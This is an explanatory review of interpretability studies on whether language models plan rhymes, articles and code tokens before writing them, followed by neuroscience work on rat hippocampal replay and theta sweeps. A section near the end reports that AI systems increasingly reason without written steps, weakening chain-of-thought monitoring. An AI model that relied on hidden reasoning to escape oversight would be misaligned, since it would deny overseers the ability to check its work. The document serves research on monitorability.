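Researchers have used rhyming verse to test whether a language model prepares later words without writing out its steps. The last word of a line has to rhyme with the line before and make sense after the words that lead up to it. A model could write most of the line freely and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose a rhyming word first and write a line that ends with it.

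### Candidate rhymes before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, finishes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, combining information about rhyme and meaning at the end of the line to favour "rabbit".

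To find out, they used the kind of features that Lin and colleagues later used in chess. They trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea. They then traced which features contributed to the word "rabbit" and which earlier features had activated those. The resulting map describes an imperfect imitation of the model, so they tested it by suppressing or adding features in the model itself.

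The map showed that at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" at each token in turn, which affected the last word only when done at the line break.

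The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" features added, the whole line changed to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One published success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that those features represent the animal at least as much as the word.

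How often the model plans a word in advance is uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they published examples from that quarter.

### A noun that selects its article

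Hanna and Ameisen require two processes for planning, and both occur when the model writes the couplet. The representation of "rabbit" at the line break causes the model to write "rabbit" several words later (forward planning) and to lead up to it with words such as "like a" (backward planning).

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same two processes over a much shorter distance. They gave models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" before the noun that makes it correct. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five wrote "a" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. Only the largest did as well on "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

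The smaller models could fail even when they were able to work out the coming word. In another task, models had to choose between "is" and "are" to continue the prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog remained, but still wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that made "an" more likely. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the model less likely to write "an", while strengthening them corrected many of its mistakes. Neither edit had much effect when the right article was "a". This makes sense if the model writes "a" by default and uses the planned noun only to switch to "an".

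Hanna and Ameisen considered two simpler explanations. The first is that the features for "accountant" directly raise the probability of "an" because of how the network's output weights are arranged. When they changed the "accountant" features while holding all other features fixed, the effect on "an" was much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through intermediate features. The second is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. This is hard to rule out for "an accountant", but it is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the model also seemed to plan.

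When the researchers steered models towards a planned noun, the models often wrote the noun but seldom the matching article. The same model can thus be much better at forward planning than at backward planning.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, studied the choice of article more broadly, in 23 open models, including some with only a billion parameters. They used 20 pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and wrote questions to which each noun was the answer. In every model, steering at the question mark from one noun towards the other changed the answer and also shifted the balance between "a" and "an".

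The two results are compatible, because the balance can shift even in a model that does not usually choose the right article. Hanna and Ameisen also found features for the planned word in some models that chose badly. But Maar and colleagues' steering vector may have changed the article directly. They built it from the average difference between questions about an eye and questions about a heart, which differ in the upcoming article as well as the noun.

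Computer code has similar dependencies, in which an early symbol makes sense only because of a later one. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, could solve. They counted a feature as planning if it favoured a particular later token and if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and removed the later token from the output.

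In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. In Python, this requires a comma after the name of the list, followed by an instruction that contains the number 1, because Python counts from zero. When the model was about to write the comma, a feature that favoured "1" was already active. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The number seems to have determined the comma much as "accountant" determined "an".

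Another of their examples, in which the model had to compute a number in a mathematical series, is less convincing. The researchers traced a plan for the "2" in the factor "n + 2" to a feature in the network's first layer at the word "find", about 160 tokens before the formula. A network has done very little computation by its first layer. Suppressing the feature changed the formula, but it may have done so by disrupting how the model processed the task.

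### Rhymes in open models

Nainani and colleagues also gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot. The model produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but no features met both of their conditions anywhere in the line. Features for the rhyme's sound and for compulsion (as in "had to grab") combined to produce "habit" only at the last word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Claude.

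However, the method could have missed a plan. Testing every feature at every token would have taken about 4.2 million tests per prompt, so the researchers kept only a set of features that could recover at least 60 per cent of the model's prediction for the next token. Features outside that set could have carried a plan, or a plan could have affected later words without changing the next one.

Maar and colleagues avoided features altogether, partly because training a transcoder is expensive. They chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight" and those ending in "-ing", and generated 105 first lines for each group. For a given layer and token, the steering vector from one group to another was

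v = 1.5 × (average activations for the second group − average activations for the first)

They calculated the averages from 85 lines per group and tested the vector on the other 20. For each model and pair of groups, they used the layer and token where steering produced the intended effect most strongly, and added the vector only at that token.

Steered models generally produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. The words before the rhyme changed too. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues concluded that implicit planning (planning in activations instead of words) is a "universal mechanism" present in models with a billion parameters or more.

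That is hard to reconcile with Nainani and colleagues' result, and even more so with Hanna and Ameisen's experiments on couplets, which found little backward planning even at 14 billion parameters. The studies intervened in different places and tested for backward planning in different ways.

### The rhyme word and the line break

Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model they tested by steering at the last word of the first line. Steering at the line break, where Lindsey and colleagues had found "rabbit", had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

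The last word of the first line is part of the prompt, so changing its activations from those of an "-ing" word to those of an "-ight" word may only change which word the model has to rhyme with. Replacing "wing" with "night" in the written prompt would also produce a different second line, but that would not be evidence of planning.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better at the line break than at the first token of the new line. The gap generally grew with model size, and in Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

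This result seems to depend on the task. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and in ordinary text a probe predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. But as Ma and Rui point out, a token that attends strongly to the earlier rhyme word will contain information about the rhyme whether or not the model uses that information later.

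They tested for use by patching activations. One prompt might end in "a sudden sense of fright" and another in "a sudden sense of fear". They copied the activations at one token from the second run into the first and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results for four of the larger models, with activations copied in all layers at once.

| Model | Copied at the last word: new rhyme (%) | Copied at the line break: new rhyme (%) |
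|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B made substantial use of the line break. Copying the line break's activations at a single layer worked best at layer 33, where it produced the new rhyme in 63 per cent of attempts. Copying the last word's activations worked well in early layers but much less well from about layer 30, where copying the line break's activations became effective. The model therefore seems to move information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break partway through its layers. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at layer 33 varied from 40 to 90 per cent between them, but a steering experiment with more data showed the same pattern.

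Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, and patching the three that attended most strongly to the rhyme word had almost none. When they patched all five so that only information from the rhyme word could pass through, the new rhyme appeared in 57 per cent of attempts. This was about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

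This is good evidence about where Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme, but weaker evidence that it plans. The model could copy the sound of "fright" to the line break and use it only when it reaches the end of the next line. Ma and Rui did not measure whether the model chose the words before the rhyme to lead up to it. In Claude, by contrast, the features represent "rabbit", which does not appear in the first line, so the model must have produced the word itself.

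### Whether the line leads up to its ending

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took a second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted its last word and the whole first line, and asked the model to complete it. Only the remaining words could then favour "trick" or another word that rhymes with "brick". Every model produced a word from the right rhyming group more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

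Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines of couplets and had Qwen-3 models complete them with the first line still in context. At the end of each first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The larger models then showed what Hanna and Ameisen define as forward planning. They produced the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent.

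They then took the line the model wrote under steering and the line it wrote normally, removed the last word from each, and had the steered model finish both. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from that line. It reached the rhyme about equally often from both, and Hanna and Ameisen concluded that there was no strong backward planning.

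This may be the less sensitive test, because the steering continues while the model chooses its last word and may be strong enough to produce the new rhyme regardless of the words before it. Maar and colleagues' test removes that influence, but their steering vectors may encode more than a sound. Lines ending in "light" or "night" are probably often about light or darkness, so an average over such lines could also push the model towards that subject, and a line about the sun would then end in "light" more often than chance.

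Both tests are also compatible with preparation that begins only a few words before the rhyme. The words "bathed in a golden" make "light" likely, so a line could pass Maar and colleagues' test even if the rhyme had not affected the model's earlier words. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models wrote most of the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that mark the approaching end of a line caused the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that attended to the first line's ending at every token, but these usually affected the prediction only towards the end of the new line.

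In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen also found features for specific words, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". They used such features to steer models on 100 openings of children's stories. The models often wrote the chosen word, and larger models more often built a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". However, few outputs made sense, contained the word and adapted the preceding words to fit it. The open models therefore seem able to prepare a short phrase, while the examples from Claude involve a whole line.

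### Looking back at a rhyme

Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Suppose a model attends to the word "wing" each time it writes a token and favours phrases that often come before words ending in "-ing". "Wing" then influences the whole line, although the model may never represent the rhyming word, such as "sing", before writing it. Maar and colleagues would count this as planning if the words leading up to the rhyme made it more likely. Nainani and colleagues would not, because they require a feature for the later word. Hanna and Ameisen also require a representation of a specific word or concept, although in their couplet experiments they treated features for a rhyme sound as the most likely plans.

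| Study | Main models | Position edited in couplets | Test for backward planning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Change the planned word and see whether the line changes | Whole lines change |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Every earlier token with a candidate feature | Suppress the later word and see whether earlier words change | None in the carrot couplet |
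| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Last word or line break | Complete the line without the first line | Above chance in every model |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 | End of the first line | Compare steered and original lines under steering | Little or none |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Last word and line break separately | None | Line break used only in Gemma-3-27B |

A model that looks back at the rhyme word is remembering. It is planning only if it also uses that memory to form a possible ending before it writes the words that depend on that ending. The features for "rabbit" and "accountant" meet this requirement. A representation of the rhyme sound at the end of the first line does not, even if it affects every later word, because it would also be there if the model were only remembering what it had read.

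### Several candidates or one goal

Most of these experiments involve a single goal. The accountant task does not require the model to evaluate any other profession. The number 1 in the sorting program is also a single later token, and a rhyme sound is a restriction on the possible words, not a choice between them. All of these results could count as look-ahead, or as planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, even if the model compared no alternatives.

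The "rabbit" and "habit" features are the best evidence of more than one candidate word. Both were active before the line began, and when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line suited to "habit". This intervention goes further than finding information about an unused correct path, as in the path-finding networks.

The fact that "rabbit" and "habit" are both active does not show that the model compares them. A prediction of how the line will end would also include both words, and removing "rabbit" from it would make "habit" more likely, just as lowering one chess move's score raises the probability of the others. The Sokoban network's weights show how one route suppresses another. The published map of the couplet shows how the rhyme activates both words and how they influence the output, but not what makes "rabbit" stronger.

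The experiments with added words suggest that the model does little to check a planned ending once it has one. It usually wrote towards whichever word the researchers had added, even though neither "rabbit" nor "green" rhymes with "light". In one case it described a chatbot "who tried to be helpful and green". A model that checked its planned ending should have had reason to reject these words, although the added features may have been strong enough to override such a check.

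A researcher could test for evaluation by keeping the rhyme the same but changing the first line so that "habit" would be a better ending for the second line than "rabbit". If the model compares the two words, the balance between their features should shift at the line break, and preventing that shift should make the second line worse. The test would also need a control for association, because a first line about addiction could activate "habit" without any evaluation of the line that would follow.

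### Training on correct text

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent the coming word and also learn how each kind of goal affects the words before it, and choosing an article requires a different mechanism from leading up to a rhyme. The model may first learn simpler ways to improve its predictions.

The usual training method may also reduce the pressure to plan. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this argument to Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan's *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). Basic training uses teacher forcing, in which a model predicts each token of an existing text from the correct tokens before it. Suppose the text reads "is an accountant" and the model predicts "a" after "is". It is penalized for that token, but it makes its next prediction from the correct "an" rather than from its own mistake.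 The "an" also makes "accountant" easier to predict.

Training still favours predicting the coming noun to some extent. If nine nouns in ten take "a", a model that does not predict the noun does best by giving "a" a probability of 90 per cent. Its average loss, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct token, is then 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33 per article. A model that predicted the noun accurately could reduce this almost to zero. But the benefit is limited to one token, and the model might reduce its total loss more by learning something else.

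The same applies to a poem. A human poet may have written "like a starving" in order to reach "rabbit", but the model receives those words before it has to predict the ending. It can therefore learn to complete rhymes that poets have set up without learning to set them up itself. But training can also reward planning, as it can reward pre-caching, because the model would predict "like" better if it anticipated "rabbit".

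When a model is trained by reinforcement learning on its own output, a poor early word leaves it with a harder line to finish. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such training may create more pressure to plan. Two of the studies are consistent with an effect of later training, though neither isolates reinforcement learning. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on their planning measures than the base versions. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B still solved the programming tasks that the tuned version had solved by improvisation, but did worse on those that involved planning. The base version did show some planning, so the later training seems to have improved an existing ability.

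### How far current models have moved on

The models in these experiments are far less capable than the strongest ones available in December 2026. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku as a lightweight model in October 2024, and the open models date from 2024 and 2025. Several of the planning measures improved with size even among these models, so the weak results for Qwen3-14B are a poor guide to what a current frontier model can do.

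There is direct evidence that unwritten reasoning has improved. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

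One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. A news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models that the institute had tested earlier were limited to problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

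*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI says it did not intend. Research at OpenAI suggests that the ability to reason without written steps may grow as a by-product of ordinary progress. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better this way when their basic training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect.

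A model can solve a hard problem silently without planning. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit at the same time, then combining the two. This takes several unwritten steps, but the model does not choose between courses of action. Astra's results show that a current model can do much more computation of some kind before it writes anything. Finding out whether the model compares possible solutions would require the same sort of tracing and intervention inside Astra.

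## Recordings from rats choosing a route

Neuroscientists looked for signs of unchosen routes in rats' brain activity years before anyone looked for them in language models. Some cells in a rat's brain fire according to the animal's location, so researchers can detect when those cells represent a place where the rat is not.

### Decoding a position from spikes

These cells are in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that rats and people need for remembering places and events. Researchers call them place cells because each one fires mainly when the animal is in a particular area, the cell's place field. A rat crossing a maze passes through one field after another, so its place cells fire in the order of its path (Drieu and Zugaro, 2019, *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration*).

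To decode a position, researchers first let the animal move around and calculate each cell's average firing rate at every location. They then count the spikes (electrical pulses) that each cell produces in a short window and work out which location best explains the counts. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, used this formula:

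P(x | spikes) = U(x) / Σ U(x′), where U(x) = [ ∏ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ ] · e^(−τ Σ fᵢ(x))

Here *x* is a location, fᵢ(x) is the average firing rate of cell *i* there, nᵢ is the number of spikes the cell produced, and τ is the length of the window. Dividing by the sum over all locations makes the probabilities add to 1. The first part makes U larger at locations where the cells that fired are normally active, and the second part makes it smaller where the cells normally produce more spikes overall. The formula gives every location the same prior probability and treats the cells as firing independently.

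Suppose one cell in the small maze fires 20 times a second in the left corridor and once a second elsewhere, and a second cell fires 20 times a second in the right corridor and once a second elsewhere. In a 20-millisecond window, the first cell fires once and the second doesn't fire. U is then 13.1 for the left corridor (20 × e^(−0.42)), 0.66 for the right corridor and 0.96 for the junction. The decoder gives the left corridor a probability of 89 per cent, even if the rat is standing at the junction.

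This kind of decoder avoids a problem that Sion met with language models. Researchers fit it to the rat's position, not to the arm the rat will reject, so it cannot learn to identify the rejected arm by eliminating the chosen one. But it outputs a position even when the firing is meaningless. Pfeiffer and Foster therefore compared the sequences they decoded with those the same method produced after they shuffled the cells' identities or moved their place fields. In the doctoral thesis *On the use of cognitive maps*, Johnson (2008) proposes also checking whether the cells fire in a consistent pattern. If the cells with fields in one distant place all fire together, the decoded position probably differs from the rat's real one because the brain is representing that place, not because the decoder made an error.

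### Theta sequences and replay

While a rat moves, the electrical activity of its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second. Within each cycle of this theta rhythm, place cells fire in a rapid theta sequence, which usually represents positions from just behind the animal to some way ahead of it. When the rat stops to eat or rest, the rhythm gives way to sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of much faster oscillation. During these bursts, place cells can trace a whole path through the maze, which researchers call replay.

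The two also differ in speed. According to Johnson, theta sequences run about 10 to 15 times faster than the rat, and replay about 40 times faster. In one example, replay took 220 milliseconds to cover a maze that usually took 10 to 12 seconds to run. Replay can also join parts of different journeys or run backwards, so it does not always repeat a journey the animal has made.

Much of the interest in theta sequences comes from how rats behave at junctions, where they sometimes stop and look down one arm and then the other before moving. Psychologists in the 1930s called this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seemed to be trying out the options without taking them. David Redish's 2016 review, *Vicarious trial and error*, treats the behaviour as a sign of deliberation. But the behaviour alone is weak evidence of planning, because a rat might also look both ways to gather sensory information,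 or because two habits favour different arms.

### Sweeps down each arm

Johnson and Redish recorded from the hippocampus during these pauses and published the results in 2007. Johnson's thesis describes the experiments in detail. In one maze, the rat passed four T-junctions in a row, and if it made a mistake at the last one, it had to travel more than three metres before it had another chance at food. In the other maze, a tone told the rat which way to turn at a single junction. The researchers recorded 237 cells from three rats over four sessions.

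The decoded position followed the rat closely until the rat paused at the important junction. The decoded position then swept ahead, first down one arm and then down the other. The sweeps lasted 0.15 seconds on average and took up about 9 per cent of the time at the junction. Johnson tested whether the activity spread forward in all directions and found that it was nearly always concentrated on one arm at a time. Sweeps also occurred when a rat had turned the wrong way and did not hear the click or tone it expected. The decoded position then moved forward to the feeder or back towards the junction.

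These recordings satisfy a condition that was hard to meet in the language-model studies, because the decoder found the unchosen arm directly in the rat's activity and no written description of the maze could have revealed it. The evidence that the rats compared the arms is weaker. Comparing them by simulation would require at least one sweep down each arm, but the rats averaged only 0.7 sweeps per lap, ranging from 0.21 to 1.10 across the four sessions. The electrodes picked up only 33 to 72 cells at a time, so they may have missed many sweeps, but in the recorded data most choices did not follow sweeps down both arms. Pfeiffer and Foster also note that this kind of activity had been hard to link to what the animal did next.

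### Sequences towards a remembered goal

Pfeiffer and Foster made that link using replay. Their four rats searched for liquid chocolate in a square arena, two metres across, with 36 small wells in the floor. The chocolate alternated between a "home" well, which stayed the same all day, and a random well that the rat had to find. The home well changed each day, so the rats had to learn a new goal. The team recorded up to 250 cells at once, several times as many as Johnson and Redish did.

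While the rats stood still, the team found 2,028 replay sequences, each lasting about a tenth of a second and covering between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. Sequences that began elsewhere in the arena ended more often at the home well than at any other well. They also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This match held in the first 19 trials of each day, when every trip home paired a starting point with a goal in a combination new to the rat, so a stored copy of an earlier journey could not explain those sequences.

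When the rats went somewhere other than home, the sequences beforehand matched that path too, and the home well appeared in them less strongly. This suggests that replay reflected the rat's current destination and not just the home well. The sequences also matched the rat's future path better than the direction it was facing, so they did not simply show whatever lay in front of it.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, but the rat need not have been choosing between routes. It may have settled on the home well and then represented a path to it, much as Claude seems to have a rhyme in mind before writing the line. The arena also had no obstacles, so the rat had little to work out once it knew the goal.

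Theta sequences can also reflect a destination. Wikenheiser and Redish (2015), in *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, found that the sequences reached further ahead when a rat was setting out for a distant goal than for a nearby one, and that their length helped to predict where the rat was going. When the rat arrived, the sequences looked much the same wherever it had started. The difference in reach could reflect an intention the rat had already formed, and it doesn't establish whether the rat had considered stopping anywhere else.

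### Two futures in alternate cycles

Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, found that alternatives were represented much more regularly. They recorded 1,756 cells in 12 rats that had to choose between a left and a right arm with no cue to which was correct. As a rat approached the junction, cells for the left arm and cells for the right arm could fire in alternating theta cycles, so that each possible future was represented for about 125 milliseconds at a time.

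If each cycle represented an arm at random, four cycles in a row would alternate perfectly one time in eight. Kay and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times and found that the shuffled cycles rarely alternated as much as the recorded ones did (p = 0.0034). They also tested each of the 141 periods of alternation separately, and 93 were unlikely to have occurred by chance. Cells skipped alternate cycles more often when the rat was approaching the junction than when it was running back along the same corridor after making its choice.

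The alternation often happened while the rats were running fast, without pausing or looking around, so the hippocampus can represent both options without vicarious trial and error. The decoded arm did not reliably predict which way the rat would turn. This is compatible with planning, since an agent comparing two routes has to represent both, whichever it chooses. But the recordings do not show the last part of Bush and colleagues' definition, that the plans influence what the agent does.

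Kay and colleagues found similar alternation between cells for opposite directions of movement, so the process is not limited to the two arms of a maze. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* argues that such firing may represent hypothetical possibilities in general, not only the animal's past and expected future. Robinson and Brandon (2021), in *Skipping ahead*, are more careful about the word "imagination", pointing out that researchers cannot study imagination in its true sense in animals, only how the brain represents plans based on memory.

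### What the prefrontal cortex adds

If the hippocampus supplies the options, the choice between them might happen elsewhere in the brain. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Tang, Shin and Jadhav (2021) recorded from both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions, as nine rats learned a W-shaped maze in a single day. From the central arm, a rat had to enter the side arm it had not visited last. By the end, the rats chose correctly on about 81 per cent of these runs.

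The team decoded activity on two timescales. They used 120-millisecond windows to follow the rat's position and current route on the slow scale, and decoded theta sequences within single cycles on the fast scale. They also looked at replay while the rats waited at the central well before setting off.

| Activity | Indicates the arm the rat will choose, before it reaches the junction | Differs between correct and incorrect runs |
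|---|---|---|
| Slow activity, hippocampus | Yes | No |
| Slow activity, prefrontal cortex | Yes | No |
| Theta sequences, hippocampus | No: both arms appear about equally | No |
| Theta sequences, prefrontal cortex | Yes | No |
| Joint replay at the central well | Yes | Yes |

The theta results fit a division of labour in which the hippocampus represents both arms and the prefrontal cortex favours one. When both regions produced a theta sequence in the same cycle, the prefrontal cortex also tended to represent the same arm as the hippocampus, but only if that was the arm the rat would choose.

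The last row of the table suggests a different account. Before runs that ended in a mistake, joint replay in the two regions was abnormal while the rat was still at the well. Once the rat set off, the theta sequences looked the same whether it was heading for the correct arm or the wrong one. Tang and colleagues consider it plausible that the rats had decided before leaving. If so, the alternation in the hippocampus came after the decision, and the prefrontal activity was keeping that decision in memory. The hippocampus would still represent an unchosen route, but this would not affect the choice on that run.

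Slow activity does not require the rat to compare routes either. Many cells fired more on the shared central stretch when the rat was about to turn one way than when it was about to turn the other. An agent that only predicts its next action would need this kind of signal. *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task* (Altamira-Camacho, Lopez-Hidalgo and colleagues, 2026) also found that hippocampal activity distinguishes between overlapping routes, in mice that set off in search of water whenever they chose. It extends the finding to more natural behaviour, but an animal can know which route it is on without having compared it with another.

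### Replay as memory

Replay might preserve memories instead of guiding the next choice. In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) gave rats a task in which the rewarded location changed over time, and examined replay just before each choice. Replay did not match where the rat went next, and more often represented places where the rat had found reward before and places it had not visited for a while. A system that maintains memories would do this, because an animal is most likely to forget the places it has not visited recently.

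The same explanation could cover part of Pfeiffer and Foster's result, because the home well was both the rat's next destination and the place where it had found chocolate most often that day. Two of their findings are harder to explain this way. The random well where the rat had just been fed rarely appeared in replay, and when the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, replay followed the new path. Tang and colleagues' data suggest how both studies could be right. In their rats, replay in the hippocampus alone covered both arms, and only replay that the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex produced together favoured the arm the rat chose. A study that recorded only from the hippocampus could therefore easily find no relation between replay and the next choice.

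### Sweeps as samples from a prediction

The theta sequences have a different rival explanation. In *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences*, Ujfalussy and Orbán (2022) asked how the brain represents uncertainty about where the animal will go. They reanalysed Pfeiffer and Foster's recordings, this time from periods when the rats were moving through the open arena, which had no junctions.

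Ujfalussy and Orbán compared several ways the cells could represent a prediction. Suppose a rat is equally likely to go left or right around a post. If its cells represented the average of the possible paths, they would point straight at the post. They could instead represent the whole range of paths at once, with both sides active in every cycle, or one possible path per cycle, picked at random according to its probability. The recordings fitted the last of these, which Ujfalussy and Orbán call sampling. In each cycle, the decoded position started close to the rat and moved ahead, and its spread increased as it moved, as expected if the more distant future is less certain.

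Successive samples also tended to differ from each other, which makes sampling more efficient, because two independent samples would show the same side of the post half the time. The same tendency would produce the alternation that Kay and colleagues observed at a fork, even if the rat did not evaluate either arm. *Learning to predict future locations with internally generated theta sequences* (Parra-Barrero and Cheng, 2023) likewise treats the sweeps as something the brain learns in order to predict where the animal will be.

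A 2025 study adds evidence that alternation is routine. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues found that sweeps in freely moving rats alternated between left and right across successive theta cycles. The pattern appeared in both the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. It occurred whether or not the rats faced a choice, and it continued during sleep. Some sweeps extended into places that the rats had never visited and could not reach. When sweeps go to both sides of a junction, researchers can therefore no longer assume that the junction caused them.

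These sweeps also count against the idea that the hippocampus forecasts what the rat will do, since a good forecast should not include places the rat cannot go. Tang and colleagues' results count against it too. By the end of training, their rats chose the correct arm about four times in five, so samples from an accurate forecast should have favoured that arm by about four to one, but hippocampal theta sequences showed the two arms about equally. A forecast that ignored which arm the rat had visited last could still produce an even split, because the rats went left and right about equally often over the whole session. Still, the sweeps look more like a survey of the surroundings than a prediction of the next turn. An animal could use such a survey to plan, or only to keep track of where things are.

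### A stored map of the future

In *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (2017), Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman propose that place cells encode a successor representation, the stored table of expected future visits. A cell for the right-hand end of the small maze would then fire most strongly at that end, but also earlier on the way there, in proportion to how often the rat goes on to reach it. If the rat has turned left and right equally often, the row for the junction contains 0.45 for each end. Cells for both ends would therefore fire at the junction, and a decoder could detect the unchosen route even if the rat wasn't simulating anything.

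Place fields do change with experience in roughly this way. In Tang and colleagues' rats, the fields grew more lopsided as the animals learned the maze, so cells began to fire further ahead of the places where they were most active. The fields were more lopsided on runs away from the central well, when the rat had to choose an arm, than on the way back. But a stored table alone does not explain the timing. Both values of 0.45 would be present throughout the approach to the junction, yet Johnson found activity for one arm at a time, and Kay and colleagues found activity for the two arms in separate cycles. The table would need an additional process that read out one future and then the other.

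Moving a barrier tests the map more directly, as the corridor swap did for the agent in the small maze. In *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers in the absence of global place field remapping*, Widloski and Foster (2022) moved both barriers and goals between sessions of a memory task for rats. Replay soon traced new paths to the new goals and rarely passed through a barrier, while the place fields stayed largely the same.

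If place fields were the stored table, they should have changed along with the routes that replay traced. They didn't, which suggests that the brain keeps a fairly stable map of places and combines it with separate knowledge of which moves are possible. This is close to having a transition model, and it answers a question Pfeiffer and Foster left open, whether replay can find a way around obstacles. But the rats had some experience of each new layout, so they could have learned parts of the new routes by running them. Avoiding a barrier also shows only that a route is workable, which is as much as the Sokoban network's weights could guarantee. It doesn't establish that the rat compared the route with another and judged it better.

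### Looking for the value of each route

To show that a rat evaluates the futures it represents, researchers would need to find a value signal tied to each path. Suppose a rat stands at the junction of the small maze, with rewards of 6 on the left and 10 on the right. Cells in a reward-related region should signal the smaller reward when the rat's hippocampus represents the left corridor and the larger one when it represents the right. If the experimenter swapped the rewards, the signals should swap too.

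The choice should also depend on those signals. Neurons are noisy, so on some runs the signal for the left corridor would exceed the signal for the right, and on those runs the rat should turn left more often than usual. If it doesn't, the brain might be calculating both values while a habit determines the turn. The researchers would also need to check that the signal came before the decision, which is harder to assume given Tang and colleagues' findings about replay at the central well.

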